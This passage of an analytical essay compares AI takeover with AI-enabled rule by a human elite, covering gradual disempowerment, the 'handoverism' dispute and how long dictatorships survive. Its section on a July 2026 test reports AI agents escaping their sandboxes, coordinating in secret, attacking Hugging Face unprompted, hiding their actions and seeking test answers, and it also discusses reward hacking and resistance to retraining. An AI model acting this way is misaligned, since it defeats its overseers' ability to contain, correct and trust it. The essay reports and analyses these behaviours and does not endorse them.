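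Many economists would explain this without a theory of oligarchy. New industries often begin with a few leaders, because some companies start before others and factories are expensive. As an industry grows, the government takes more interest in it, and its companies hire lobbyists. The AI companies were late to do so. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million on lobbying in every quarter since 2021, and Google often spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported together.

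The sums are also tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $8,000 it took in. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much the government has to give away. They concluded that campaign donations mostly don't buy votes in Congress, since companies would otherwise donate far more. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a record sum does not show that any company got what it wanted.

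The companies also want different things. Amodei's money supported Bores and Brockman's opposed him. Gross expected the Establishment to quarrel constantly like this while moving in one direction. Both networks want Americans to build and use a great deal of AI, so neither represented voters who did not want this. But those voters had other candidates, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology companies.

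The ordinary view is mostly right about 2026, but it relies on conditions that advanced AI might change. Employees stopped Brockman's donation because OpenAI needed them. Voters punished the industry's candidates partly because they could see the data centres and the layoffs. Rivals kept one another in check because none of them had a lasting lead. Hadshar's scenario requires all of these checks to weaken, and nobody has shown that they will.

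Americans have broken up dominant companies before, which gives the ordinary view some further support. Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of the country's oil by 1880. Congress passed an antitrust law in 1890, and in 1911 the Supreme Court used it to split the company into 34 parts. The breakup came 21 years after the law passed, whereas Apex needs six years in Hadshar's story.

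## Control by AI compared with control by a human elite

In Hadshar's story, Apex AI's executives come to run the country because their AI systems reliably favour Apex. If the systems had secretly worked toward another goal, the executives could have ended the same six years as powerless as everyone else, and the public might not have noticed any difference.

### Where the two arguments overlap

People who fear control by a human elite imagine an aligned AI that serves a few people, while those who fear control by AI usually imagine a misaligned AI that seeks power. The two arguments share most of their premises.

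| Premise | An aligned AI serves a few people | A misaligned AI seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI can do the fighting, administering and persuading that used to take many people | The same |
| Access | Someone connects it to weapons, networks or money | The same, or it breaks into them |
| Motive | A person or group wants to rule | Training produces a goal that control would serve |
| Obedience | The AI does what these people ask | The AI does what nobody asked |
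| Resistance | Opponents notice too late, or lack AI of their own | Opponents notice too late, or can't trust their own AI |

Replacing soldiers with robots makes it easier for either an AI or a human elite to take control, so evidence about automation and hacking is relevant to both risks. Secret loyalties and exclusive access, two of the Forethought researchers' three risk factors for coups, also apply to control by AI. An auditor who can only question a model would probably find an accidental goal as hard to detect as a planted loyalty.

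Many people have tried to rule, but it is less obvious why an AI would. The usual explanation, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that control helps with almost any goal, because a system can do more with extra computers and money, and can do nothing once someone switches it off. This applies best to open-ended goals, since a system with a narrow goal, such as finishing a tax return by a deadline, would gain little from running a country.

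The argument that a human elite could use AI to entrench its rule assumes that alignment succeeds and the systems obey the people who control them, while the argument that a power-seeking AI could take control assumes that alignment fails. Better alignment therefore reduces the danger from AI but may increase the danger from people. A single country could still face both dangers, because one company might succeed at aligning its systems while a competitor fails.

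### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on AI motives comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured the hacking skills of more than 1,000 AI agents that were meant to work alone. The agents escaped their isolated environments, talked to one another in English on secret message boards, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of them took part over several days. No human had told them to attack another company, according to enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate, said that the model knew it was breaking the rules. At one point the agents looked for ways to hide what they had done.

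Other OpenAI agents had taken over an abandoned German-language programming wiki in May. Their job was to collect simple facts, such as population figures, but they soon began looking for ways to see test questions in advance.

Paul Christiano co-invented a training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He discussed the July attack in three public lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board he sits. In his account, developers score an AI's work, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores, including cheating. When developers punish cheating, the AI sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, because the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own test. However, the agents did not see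 people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

Sceptics emphasise those two missing steps. A column in the conservative Daily Wire, *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses*, complained that a researcher who had warned of catastrophe never explained how AI would get from hacking one website to destroying humanity. The column is partisan, but the complaint is fair. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something. METR, one of the groups OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

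Christiano answers that a much more capable system might seize control of its scoring and then have to keep people from taking that control back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is possible, but doubts that most people would believe it and lists several ways the process could stop. The AI might get its high score and stop there, decide that the risk was too great, or reveal itself in time.

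The attack is strong evidence that large groups of agents can cooperate, break out of their limits and knowingly ignore the rules, but weak evidence that they want to govern anyone. The seven hundred agents attacked together without orders, so they could presumably also do so on a human ruler's orders, if somebody worked out how to make them obey.

### Losing control without a seizure

An AI might not need any ambition for people to lose control to it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the main argument for this view, in six steps:

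1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
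5. Problems spread from one area to another. For example, a company can use its wealth to obtain favourable laws, which make it wealthier.
6. If all these systems drift the same way, people could lose any real influence over resources or events, and might eventually be unable even to feed themselves.

The third step resembles the intelligence curse that Drago and Laine describe, but in their version a few rulers or owners remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think elites could lose control too. Suppose one shipping company's board takes a week to review each big decision, while a competitor lets AI decide within seconds. The slower company loses customers until its shareholders replace the board with one that interferes less. Both companies' boards can still legally overrule the AI, but they would lose too much business if they did. A general whose enemy has automated its command faces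 the same pressure to let AI decide.

Every AI system in this example could be perfectly aligned with its owner, so 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* treats the problem as separate from power-seeking AI and as one that might remain even if researchers prevented AI from scheming.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out politics. They describe many effects that speed the process up and none that slow it down, and the public in their account slides towards catastrophe without seriously resisting. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to provoke major conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives. The 43 American cities that voted to restrict data centres in November 2026 are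 a small example of what he has in mind.

Resistance of this kind would work best early, while strikes still cost employers money and officials still need votes. Jedlička's objection therefore shows that gradual disempowerment is far from inevitable, but people who waited might not be able to stop it.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether civilisation is organised around human flourishing even now. If it is not, the decline began long before AI, and AI would take away less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. But world life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, so existing institutions must be serving people to some extent.

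The claim that elites would lose control to AI depends on competition. After the merger, Apex's executives could overrule their AI without losing many customers, because those customers would have few alternatives. Fierce competition makes gradual disempowerment more likely, while control by a human elite becomes more likely if one group has a long lead.

### Three hard cases

Whether people could still overrule the AI is usually a good test of who is in control, but it can be difficult to apply.

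The LessWrong post *Types of Handoff to AIs* uses the term "decision handoff" for situations in which people are formally in charge but AI makes most of the important decisions. This would happen if a president followed AI advice on every problem because he couldn't understand the reasoning well enough to question it. In the post's example, set in 2028, an army of AI systems must obey an Oversight Committee, but in practice the systems make nearly all the important decisions. One commenter adds that a president who decided everything himself, but relied on briefings written by AI, would be in much the same position.

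A president who relies on AI advice he doesn't understand keeps control if he sets the aims and has some independent way to check whether the advice worked. An airline passenger is in a similar position, since she can't fly the plane but chooses the destination and knows if she has landed in the wrong city. The president loses control when the same system recommends a policy and also reports how it turned out, because he would then never have a reason to refuse the advice, even though he still could.

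Even a careful president might lose the ability to judge AI's work. A comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, another LessWrong post, argues that people can evaluate difficult work because they have done similar work themselves, and that those who only review AI's output gradually lose that skill and may not notice.

A different problem arises when an AI obeys values that one company wrote. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Garrison Lovely notes in his newsletter Obsolete that Anthropic once helped consult around 1,000 Americans about this document, but that companies decide for themselves whether to use such advice. Suppose most government offices ran on Claude. As long as Anthropic could rewrite the constitution and retrain the models, humans at an unelected company would hold control, however kind the company's values were. If the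 models resisted the rewriting because it conflicted with the old text, the AI would hold control, even though people had written every word of that text. Amodei suggested in a February podcast that elected legislatures might eventually have a say in the constitution, but he thought they were too slow for that role yet.

The last case involves plotters who lose control of the AI that helped them. In January 1933 Franz von Papen and other German conservatives persuaded President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, believing they could control him. By that summer Hitler had banned the other parties, and in 1934 his men murdered one of Papen's closest aides. A president who seized power with a misaligned robot army might lose control of it in a similar way. An AI could also start such a plot by offering help to an ambitious general.

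A coup that begins as human-run control and ends as AI-run control could fall under either risk, so a forecaster who estimates the two risks separately and adds them may count it twice.

### Do the AI companies plan to hand over control?

"Handoverism" is a critical name for the view that people should eventually let AI take charge. It became the subject of a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) appeared in Axios and described the views of people inside Anthropic. Unnamed sources said some employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should safely give authority to AI rather than fight to keep it, as summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both recently said publicly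 that people should stay in control.

Lawyers had also brought to light an old internal slide by Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. In it, Kaplan asked what the company's vision was for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years, and suggested in brackets "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide reads like a prompt for discussion, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the suggestion.

Amodei answered the same day. He called the claim that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd" and said he had argued for democratic control of AI in hundreds of pages of essays. He wrote that people should not give up self-government for efficiency, even if autocracy did make faster or better decisions than democracy, as its advocates have long claimed. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He added that he had never been afraid to defend unpopular views and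 would defend this one if he held it. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints most of the post.

Amodei also thought that Axios had confused governing with doing tasks. He was happy for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug, but more cautious about letting it build the next generation of AI, because improvement might outrun human control. Anthropic does not expect this to be safe without meaningful human supervision. Even so, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that the company said Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human agency while selling much the same automation.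 He wanted decisions about automation spread among governments, companies and individuals.

Lovely was not satisfied, and asked whether any public would vote to build a technology meant to replace its labour. He pointed out that nobody had held such a vote. He sees a great difference between individuals each choosing to hand over certain decisions and a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone. In his view, a process that lets people adjust AI but never refuse it isn't democratic.

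Mowshowitz accepts that the denial matches what Amodei has always said in public. But he complains that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for keeping people in charge of AI much more capable than they are. Dean Ball has described handing control to AI as the industry's "silent consensus". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, rejects that view. As an alternative, Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed using well-aligned AI to monitor other systems and stop misaligned ones from becoming dangerous. But he thinks the current path would fail, because AI is improving too fast.

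Amodei's denial is good evidence of what he intends but little evidence of where automation leads, because the distinction he draws between tasks and government may fail in practice. Assessing a tax return is a task, and so are drafting a regulation, ranking visa applicants and advising a minister which of three bills to support. An office could automate each one for a sensible reason and end up with AI doing most of the governing. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this could happen without anyone wanting AI to take over.

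### Which is more likely?

Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, so that even the American president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US army. His estimates come from the lectures and from a Dwarkesh Patel podcast interview that Mowshowitz quotes, and they cover several different questions.

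| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way | "Something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover | Governments and companies respond realistically | Lower, but still exceptionally high |
| Superintelligence within a year | Nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |
| Loss of control within a year | No further condition | Closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent |
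| Loss of control within a year | Developers take no precautions that would significantly slow them | Well above 10 per cent |

The figures are roughly consistent, since a one-in-three chance of superintelligence multiplied by an even chance of losing control of it gives about 17 per cent. But they are all guesses. Christiano says he has neither a model nor a set of similar past events to base a number on, and that someone else might reasonably say 10 or 90 per cent.

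Sceptics think this whole account is wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. The later attack on Hugging Face makes that view harder to hold about the AI of 2026, though OpenAI did eventually stop the agents involved.

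Control by a human elite has more historical precedent than control by AI. Hundreds of coups have succeeded, and no AI has ever governed a country. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Chris Hedges interviewed Jill Lepore about her book on the artificial state and described her as more worried by the people who wield AI than by AI itself. History supports this worry, but it can't settle which threat is greater, because there were no machines in the past that might have tried to take power.

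### Which would be worse?

A human ruler shares some values with the people he rules. He needs breathable air and edible food, probably loves a few people, and may want others to admire him. An AI that needed only electricity might not keep the planet habitable. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover or soon afterwards.

Human rulers also die. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An AI doesn't age, and it can make copies of itself.

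Human rulers can be deliberately cruel. The Khmer Rouge tortured thousands of prisoners in a former school in Phnom Penh, mostly to extract confessions to imaginary crimes. An AI that didn't care about people would have no obvious reason to do this, and it would not hate an ethnic minority or enjoy humiliating a rival. A cruel ruler with obedient machines might do more harm than Pol Pot, because he would not depend on finding people willing to torture for him.

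Control by AI seems more likely to kill nearly everyone, while control by a human elite seems more likely to make people suffer on purpose. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than a long tyranny should probably fear control by AI more, unless it is much less likely. Someone who thinks a life of torture is worse than no life could reasonably disagree.

Neither control by AI nor control by a human elite has to be harsh. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times essay, the journalist Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a red button that would make China far more powerful than the United States but make Americans richer than ever. They would get new medicines and cheap energy, and would hardly have to work. He thinks many people who build AI are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI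 in China's place, and that people could never regain the control they gave up.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* is more hopeful and suggests that the AI systems might hand decisions back, either because they conclude that people would regard the handover as a mistake or because they finish the job they took over to do. But this relies on the AI's goodwill, much as the voters in Hadshar's rich country rely on the goodwill of their rulers. People can also hope that a human ruler's generals will turn on him, while the equivalent hope under AI would be a rival system, which might not care about them either.

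### When the remedies conflict

The usual precautions against dangerous AI restrict it to a few secure organizations. A government can inspect three laboratories more easily than three hundred, and there are fewer places to steal the technology from. Christiano worries that if a company built very powerful AI and then paused for safety, someone would steal it and continue. But restricting AI to a few organizations would also help anyone plotting to seize power. Spreading the technology widely would give the plotter's opponents AI too, but it would also make it more likely that someone loses control of it.

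A simple model with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose each organisation with the most powerful AI has a 3 per cent chance of losing control of it, and nobody can stop an AI that has escaped. Each organisation's leaders also have a 20 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and each rival has a 50 per cent chance of stopping them. All these events are independent.

| Organisations | Chance that AI takes control | Chance that people seize power | Chance of either | Chance of either, if rivals can also stop an escaped AI |
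|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 9% | 14% | 22% | 16% |
| 5 | 14% | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.4% | 27% | 0.4% |

With these numbers, five organisations are slightly safer than one or ten. In the last column, each rival also has an even chance of stopping an escaped AI, so spreading the technology reduces both dangers. People who disagree about how many organisations should have powerful AI may therefore be disagreeing about whether one group's AI can contain another's. Barak's plan assumes it can. The model makes large numbers look safer than they are in one respect, because it treats the chances as independent. If ten companies trained their systems in the same way, the systems might all fail for the same reason.

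Safer methods reduce the risk however many organisations there are. With five organisations and no way to stop an escaped AI, halving each organisation's chance of losing control from 3 to 1.5 per cent would reduce the combined risk from 19 to 13 per cent.

### Governments that take control for security

Governments may take control of AI before anyone settles how control by AI compares with control by a human elite. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that states will treat AI as they treated tanks and missiles, because they have always taken over technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence. This would be an example of securitisation, in which a government moves an issue out of ordinary politics by treating it as a threat to national security.

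He expects it to happen through a series of reasonable questions. Officials first ask AI companies to consult them informally, and the companies agree, partly out of fear of something stricter. Then the officials ask whether people could strip the safeguards from an openly released model, and whether thieves could break into the data centres. The companies can only answer that these things are unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an intelligence agency, so each answer justifies a little more control.

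Leicht also thinks such control could last. When the printing press spread, states were too weak to stop it. Modern states are much stronger. They failed to contain strong encryption because it was so hard to track, but AI depends on chips and huge data centres, which governments can watch. A government could also use its own advanced AI to monitor everyone else's.

He is probably right about the incentives, but too confident about the result. In September 2026 the Trump administration settled for a voluntary accord with AI companies, after Trump had promised not to stifle them.

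Leicht doesn't oppose securitisation, since he thinks the threats are real, but he wants to divide oversight between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. The first division would do little in the United States, where the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies of both kinds. The other two matter more because they involve people the president can't dismiss.

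Some people suspect that safety rules mainly protect the companies that ask for them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. Critics also see hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the companies see new models weeks before the public does.

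A company can honestly believe in a rule that also protects it, so showing that it is sincere doesn't rebut the charge. Asking whom the rule burdens is more useful. California's AI law puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so if anything it favors start-ups. A ban on openly released models, by contrast, would remove some of the largest companies' cheapest competitors, whatever its supporters intended.

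### Measures against both

Some measures would reduce both dangers. Auditors with access to a model's training data and inner workings can look for both planted loyalties and accidental goals. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, wants companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would help governments detect AI that was improving beyond human control, or an executive who no longer needed human staff.

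Slowing AI's improvement of itself would also help with both risks, since it would give researchers time to fix alignment and rivals time to catch up. But someone would have to enforce the slowdown, and a government that did so alone could keep advancing its own AI while holding back everyone else's. Amodei told CBS in September that he feared one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He suggested some form of joint oversight by several democracies, which he thought would take years.

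Training AI to refuse unlawful orders is harder to get right. A robot that refuses a president's order to arrest the legislature protects people from him, but it is also a small step towards control by AI, because the robot decides for itself which orders are lawful. One compromise is to let it refuse to act but never resist correction or shutdown. In a coup, such a robot would let the president's engineers retrain it, so the compromise works only if retraining needs the consent of several people who don't all answer to him.

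A safeguard can easily leave out the person at the top. For example, the United States requires at least two officers to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so that no single officer can start a war, but the president can order a launch alone.

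## Whether such rule would last

Even a president with unchecked power will grow old and die. Nobody could vote Stalin or Mao out, but within a few years of each man's death, his successors had abandoned many of his policies. Anyone who fears that AI could entrench rule by a few people has to explain why such rule would outlast earlier dictatorships.

Lock-in depends on how secure a regime's future is, not on how long it has already lasted. The Venetian nobility ruled for 500 years, but they had strong enemies for much of that time and could have fallen far sooner. A regime that nobody could ever defeat would be locked in from the start. According to *What is lock-in*, a post that compares several definitions, the physicist Jess Riedel uses the term more narrowly, to mean that a single advanced AI makes the world's highest decisions and its values never change.

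Rulers can also keep power while their aims change. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, but it now admits private business owners, a group whose companies Mao seized. Either the rulers or their values could therefore be locked in without the other.

### How long dictatorships last and how they end

In 2014, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published a list of 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as continuing while the same kind of group governs by the same basic rules, so one regime can include several rulers. About half of the regime changes they found replaced one autocracy with another, as when Iran's clergy took over from the shah's government in 1979. A country's people could therefore spend centuries under rulers they can't remove, even if no single regime lasted long.

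Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person 15, and single-party regimes 23. These averages understate how long the strongest regimes last, because some have not ended. The Soviet communists ruled for 74 years, and North Korea's have now ruled for 78.

Individual dictators mostly fall to people close to them. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention 16. A dictator's natural death rarely ends his regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases.

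Economic failure and loss of faith are harder to count as causes of a government's fall because they usually act indirectly. A government that can't pay its soldiers may fall to a coup, and one whose leaders no longer believe in it may give in to protesters even though it could shoot them.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*) to the power of *T*. On average it lasts 1/*h* years, so Geddes's 23 years for single-party regimes corresponds to a yearly risk of a little over 4 per cent.

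| Yearly chance of collapse | Average life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 8% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.5% | 95% | 90% |

A regime would need a yearly risk of ending of about 0.07 per cent to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. That is roughly a sixtieth of the risk for the average single-party regime, so modest improvements in surveillance or policing would not be enough.

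Assuming a constant yearly risk of collapse may underestimate a regime's chances of surviving. Dictators who get through their first years usually become harder to remove, and some regimes are much sturdier than others from the start. If 90 of 100 regimes each had a 6 per cent yearly risk of collapse and the other 10 had a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the average risk would begin at 5.4 per cent. If every regime had that average risk each year, fewer than one in 100 would last a century. With the mixed risks, about nine would, nearly all of them from the sturdy ten. Even if most AI-backed dictatorships were as fragile as ordinary ones, a few exceptions could last for centuries.

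A constant rate could also be too optimistic, because dangers come in clusters. In 1989 communist governments lost power in six countries in eastern Europe within months. AI might also bring many new dangers at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in a decade, while people and their institutions would struggle to keep up. A ruling group would struggle too. If each major invention gave somebody a new way to overthrow the group, it might face as much danger in ten years as it would previously have faced in a hundred.

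### Caplan's totalitarian threat

The economist Bryan Caplan thought totalitarian regimes had been short-lived mostly because of bad luck, not because they were bound to be ("The Totalitarian Threat," in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Hitler had no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only defeat in war removed the Nazis. His generals had wanted a less aggressive policy, so nothing inside the system forced him to start that war. Misery did not bring down the communists either. Their rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

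Caplan thinks these regimes softened because of who succeeded their leaders. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm largely for themselves. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable men from the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them. Senior officials had lost faith in the system partly because they could travel and saw that people in other countries were richer and happier.

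This leaves totalitarian rulers with a dilemma. They can isolate the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did, so that future leaders never see anything better. But then they can't borrow foreign ideas, and eventually a stronger country may be able to remove them at little risk to itself. Japan's shoguns, though not totalitarian, followed a similar policy from the 1630s, keeping out most foreigners and forbidding Japanese people to leave. It worked for over two centuries, until American warships that they could not match arrived in 1853. The last shogun lost power 15 years later.

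A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma, because its leaders would have no better country to visit and no rival to keep up with. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states sharing the planet, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as secure. He therefore regards any move towards world government as a great political danger, even when its purpose is to prevent another catastrophe. The journalist Robert Wright had asked whether people would rather risk a biological attack or let international inspectors search their freezers for anthrax. Caplan replied that this considers only the best case. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere else to go.

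Commenting on Caplan's blog post *What the Future* (Econlib, 2005), Herb Kahler objected that would-be despots usually justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have. Caplan also cites Orwell's idea that hostile states help to keep one another's supporters fervent. So a regime without rivals would be safer from invasion and unflattering comparisons, but might find it harder to justify its strictness to the public.

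On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours rates the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. History can't settle the question. If a world government collapsed at the same rate as past single-party regimes, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be practically zero, so Caplan's estimate depends entirely on it being a different kind of regime from any before it.

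Historians also disagree about why the communist regimes changed. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Gorbachev inherited a country that had already lost a sixty-year economic competition with the West and would run down without drastic reform. This account gives economic failure more weight than Caplan does, but it also makes the failure depend on having a rival. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, a podcast episode about his book on the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, Torigian (2023) rejects the usual story that Khrushchev and Deng won because other leaders preferred their policies. He thinks personal prestige, damaging material about rivals, and control of soldiers and secret police mattered more. If he is right, reform was even less inevitable than it looks. But it would also be harder for a would-be totalitarian to follow Caplan's advice to consider only hardliners for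 the top job, since leaders don't simply choose the winner.

In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan later wrote that revolutions select bloodthirsty true believers and that the dictators who follow them are usually a big improvement. But dictatorships can get worse again. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China has returned to totalitarian rule. He thinks its one real chance of lasting change came in October 1987, when the party might have given the reformer Zhao Ziyang more authority, though he puts the odds below even.

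### Goals that machines keep

For Caplan, the most dangerous technology would be anything that solved the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, one of the researchers behind "AI-Enabled Coups", makes the case with Riedel and Carl Shulman that AI could do this. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), they consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant work at least as well as people. Their argument has three main steps:

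1. Computers can preserve information almost perfectly by keeping many copies and correcting any copy that differs from the rest. If a ruler's goals were too subtle to write down, a detailed simulation of his mind might preserve them, and AI systems could consult it about new cases.
2. AI systems that pursued these goals would not age or need heirs. If one of them began to change its aims, the others could detect this and restore it from the original.
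3. If most of the world's economic and military powers gave an institution of this kind enough force to defend itself, no rebel or rival could remove it.

"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. It claims only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it.

Copying an AI system's goals across several systems can make them much less likely to be lost. Suppose nine systems have the same goals, and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong every year. At the end of each year, the majority resets any system whose goals differ. The goals are lost only if at least five systems go wrong in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 80 million a year, or little more than 1 per cent over a million years.

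But systems built the same way may share the same flaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If such a flaw had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of corrupting all nine systems together, the systems would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Adding more copies would not reduce this risk. The institution could use systems of different designs, but these might interpret the ruler's goals differently, so it would need a way to settle their disputes.

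If the ruler's heirs can change the AI's goals, the problem of succession returns. If nobody can, then no human group can overrule the AI, and human-run control becomes AI-run control when the ruler dies. The ruler would also have to get everything right in advance, because nobody could correct the goals later. A ruler who froze his views in 1900 would have left no instructions about nuclear weapons or the internet, and a simulation of his mind would have had to work out what he would have thought about both.

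Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it isn't based on an in-depth technical report. "AGI and Lock-in" later supplied much of the missing detail. It makes a good case that physics and computing would allow lock-in, but it has to assume that somebody can give AI exactly the goals they want, which nobody yet knows how to do.

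### What AI would do to each cause of collapse

Most rulers would never create an institution that lasts forever, but they could stay in power longer if AI dealt with the ordinary causes of collapse.

| Cause of collapse | If people rule with AI | If AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | AI weakens it at most | AI removes it |
| Splits in the elite | AI weakens it, and removes it if one person commands everything | It remains if several systems have different goals |
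| Revolt | AI weakens it greatly | AI weakens it greatly |
| Defeat in war | It remains as long as there are strong rivals | The same |
| Economic failure | AI weakens it | AI weakens it |
| Leaders who lose faith | AI weakens it | It remains if the systems' goals can change |

AI would probably make the most difference by making revolt harder. Surveillance already seems to reduce unrest, and in both Leipzig and Dhaka the rulers fell because armed men held back from using force against protesters, which machines might still use. Economic failure would be less of a threat to rulers who no longer relied on the public for taxes or soldiers.

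Splits in the elite have removed more dictators than anything else. A ruler who needs fewer supporters to stay in power has fewer people who could betray him, and one who commanded every machine himself would have hardly any. A council of nine executives would be less secure, since each might fear that another was trying to gain sole control of the machines. They could require six votes for any order, but then any four of them could block action in an emergency.

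AI could help rulers screen possible successors for signs of doubt, but people's aims can change after they take power. Chiang Ching-kuo ran Taiwan's secret police for his father in the 1950s and would almost certainly have passed such screening. As president, he let an opposition party organise and in 1987 lifted martial law, which had been in force for 38 years.

AI protects a regime less from defeat in war than from other causes of collapse, because a rival state can have AI too. Such defeats may already be rare for the best-armed regimes, since no country has ever invaded a nuclear-armed state and overthrown its government. But even a small yearly risk adds up over centuries. Suppose a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, with 4.5 points from domestic causes and 0.5 from war. If AI removed every domestic cause, the regime would have a 78 per cent chance of lasting 50 years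 but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 500. Its average life would rise from 20 years to 200, which would be terrible for the people under it but still well short of lock-in.

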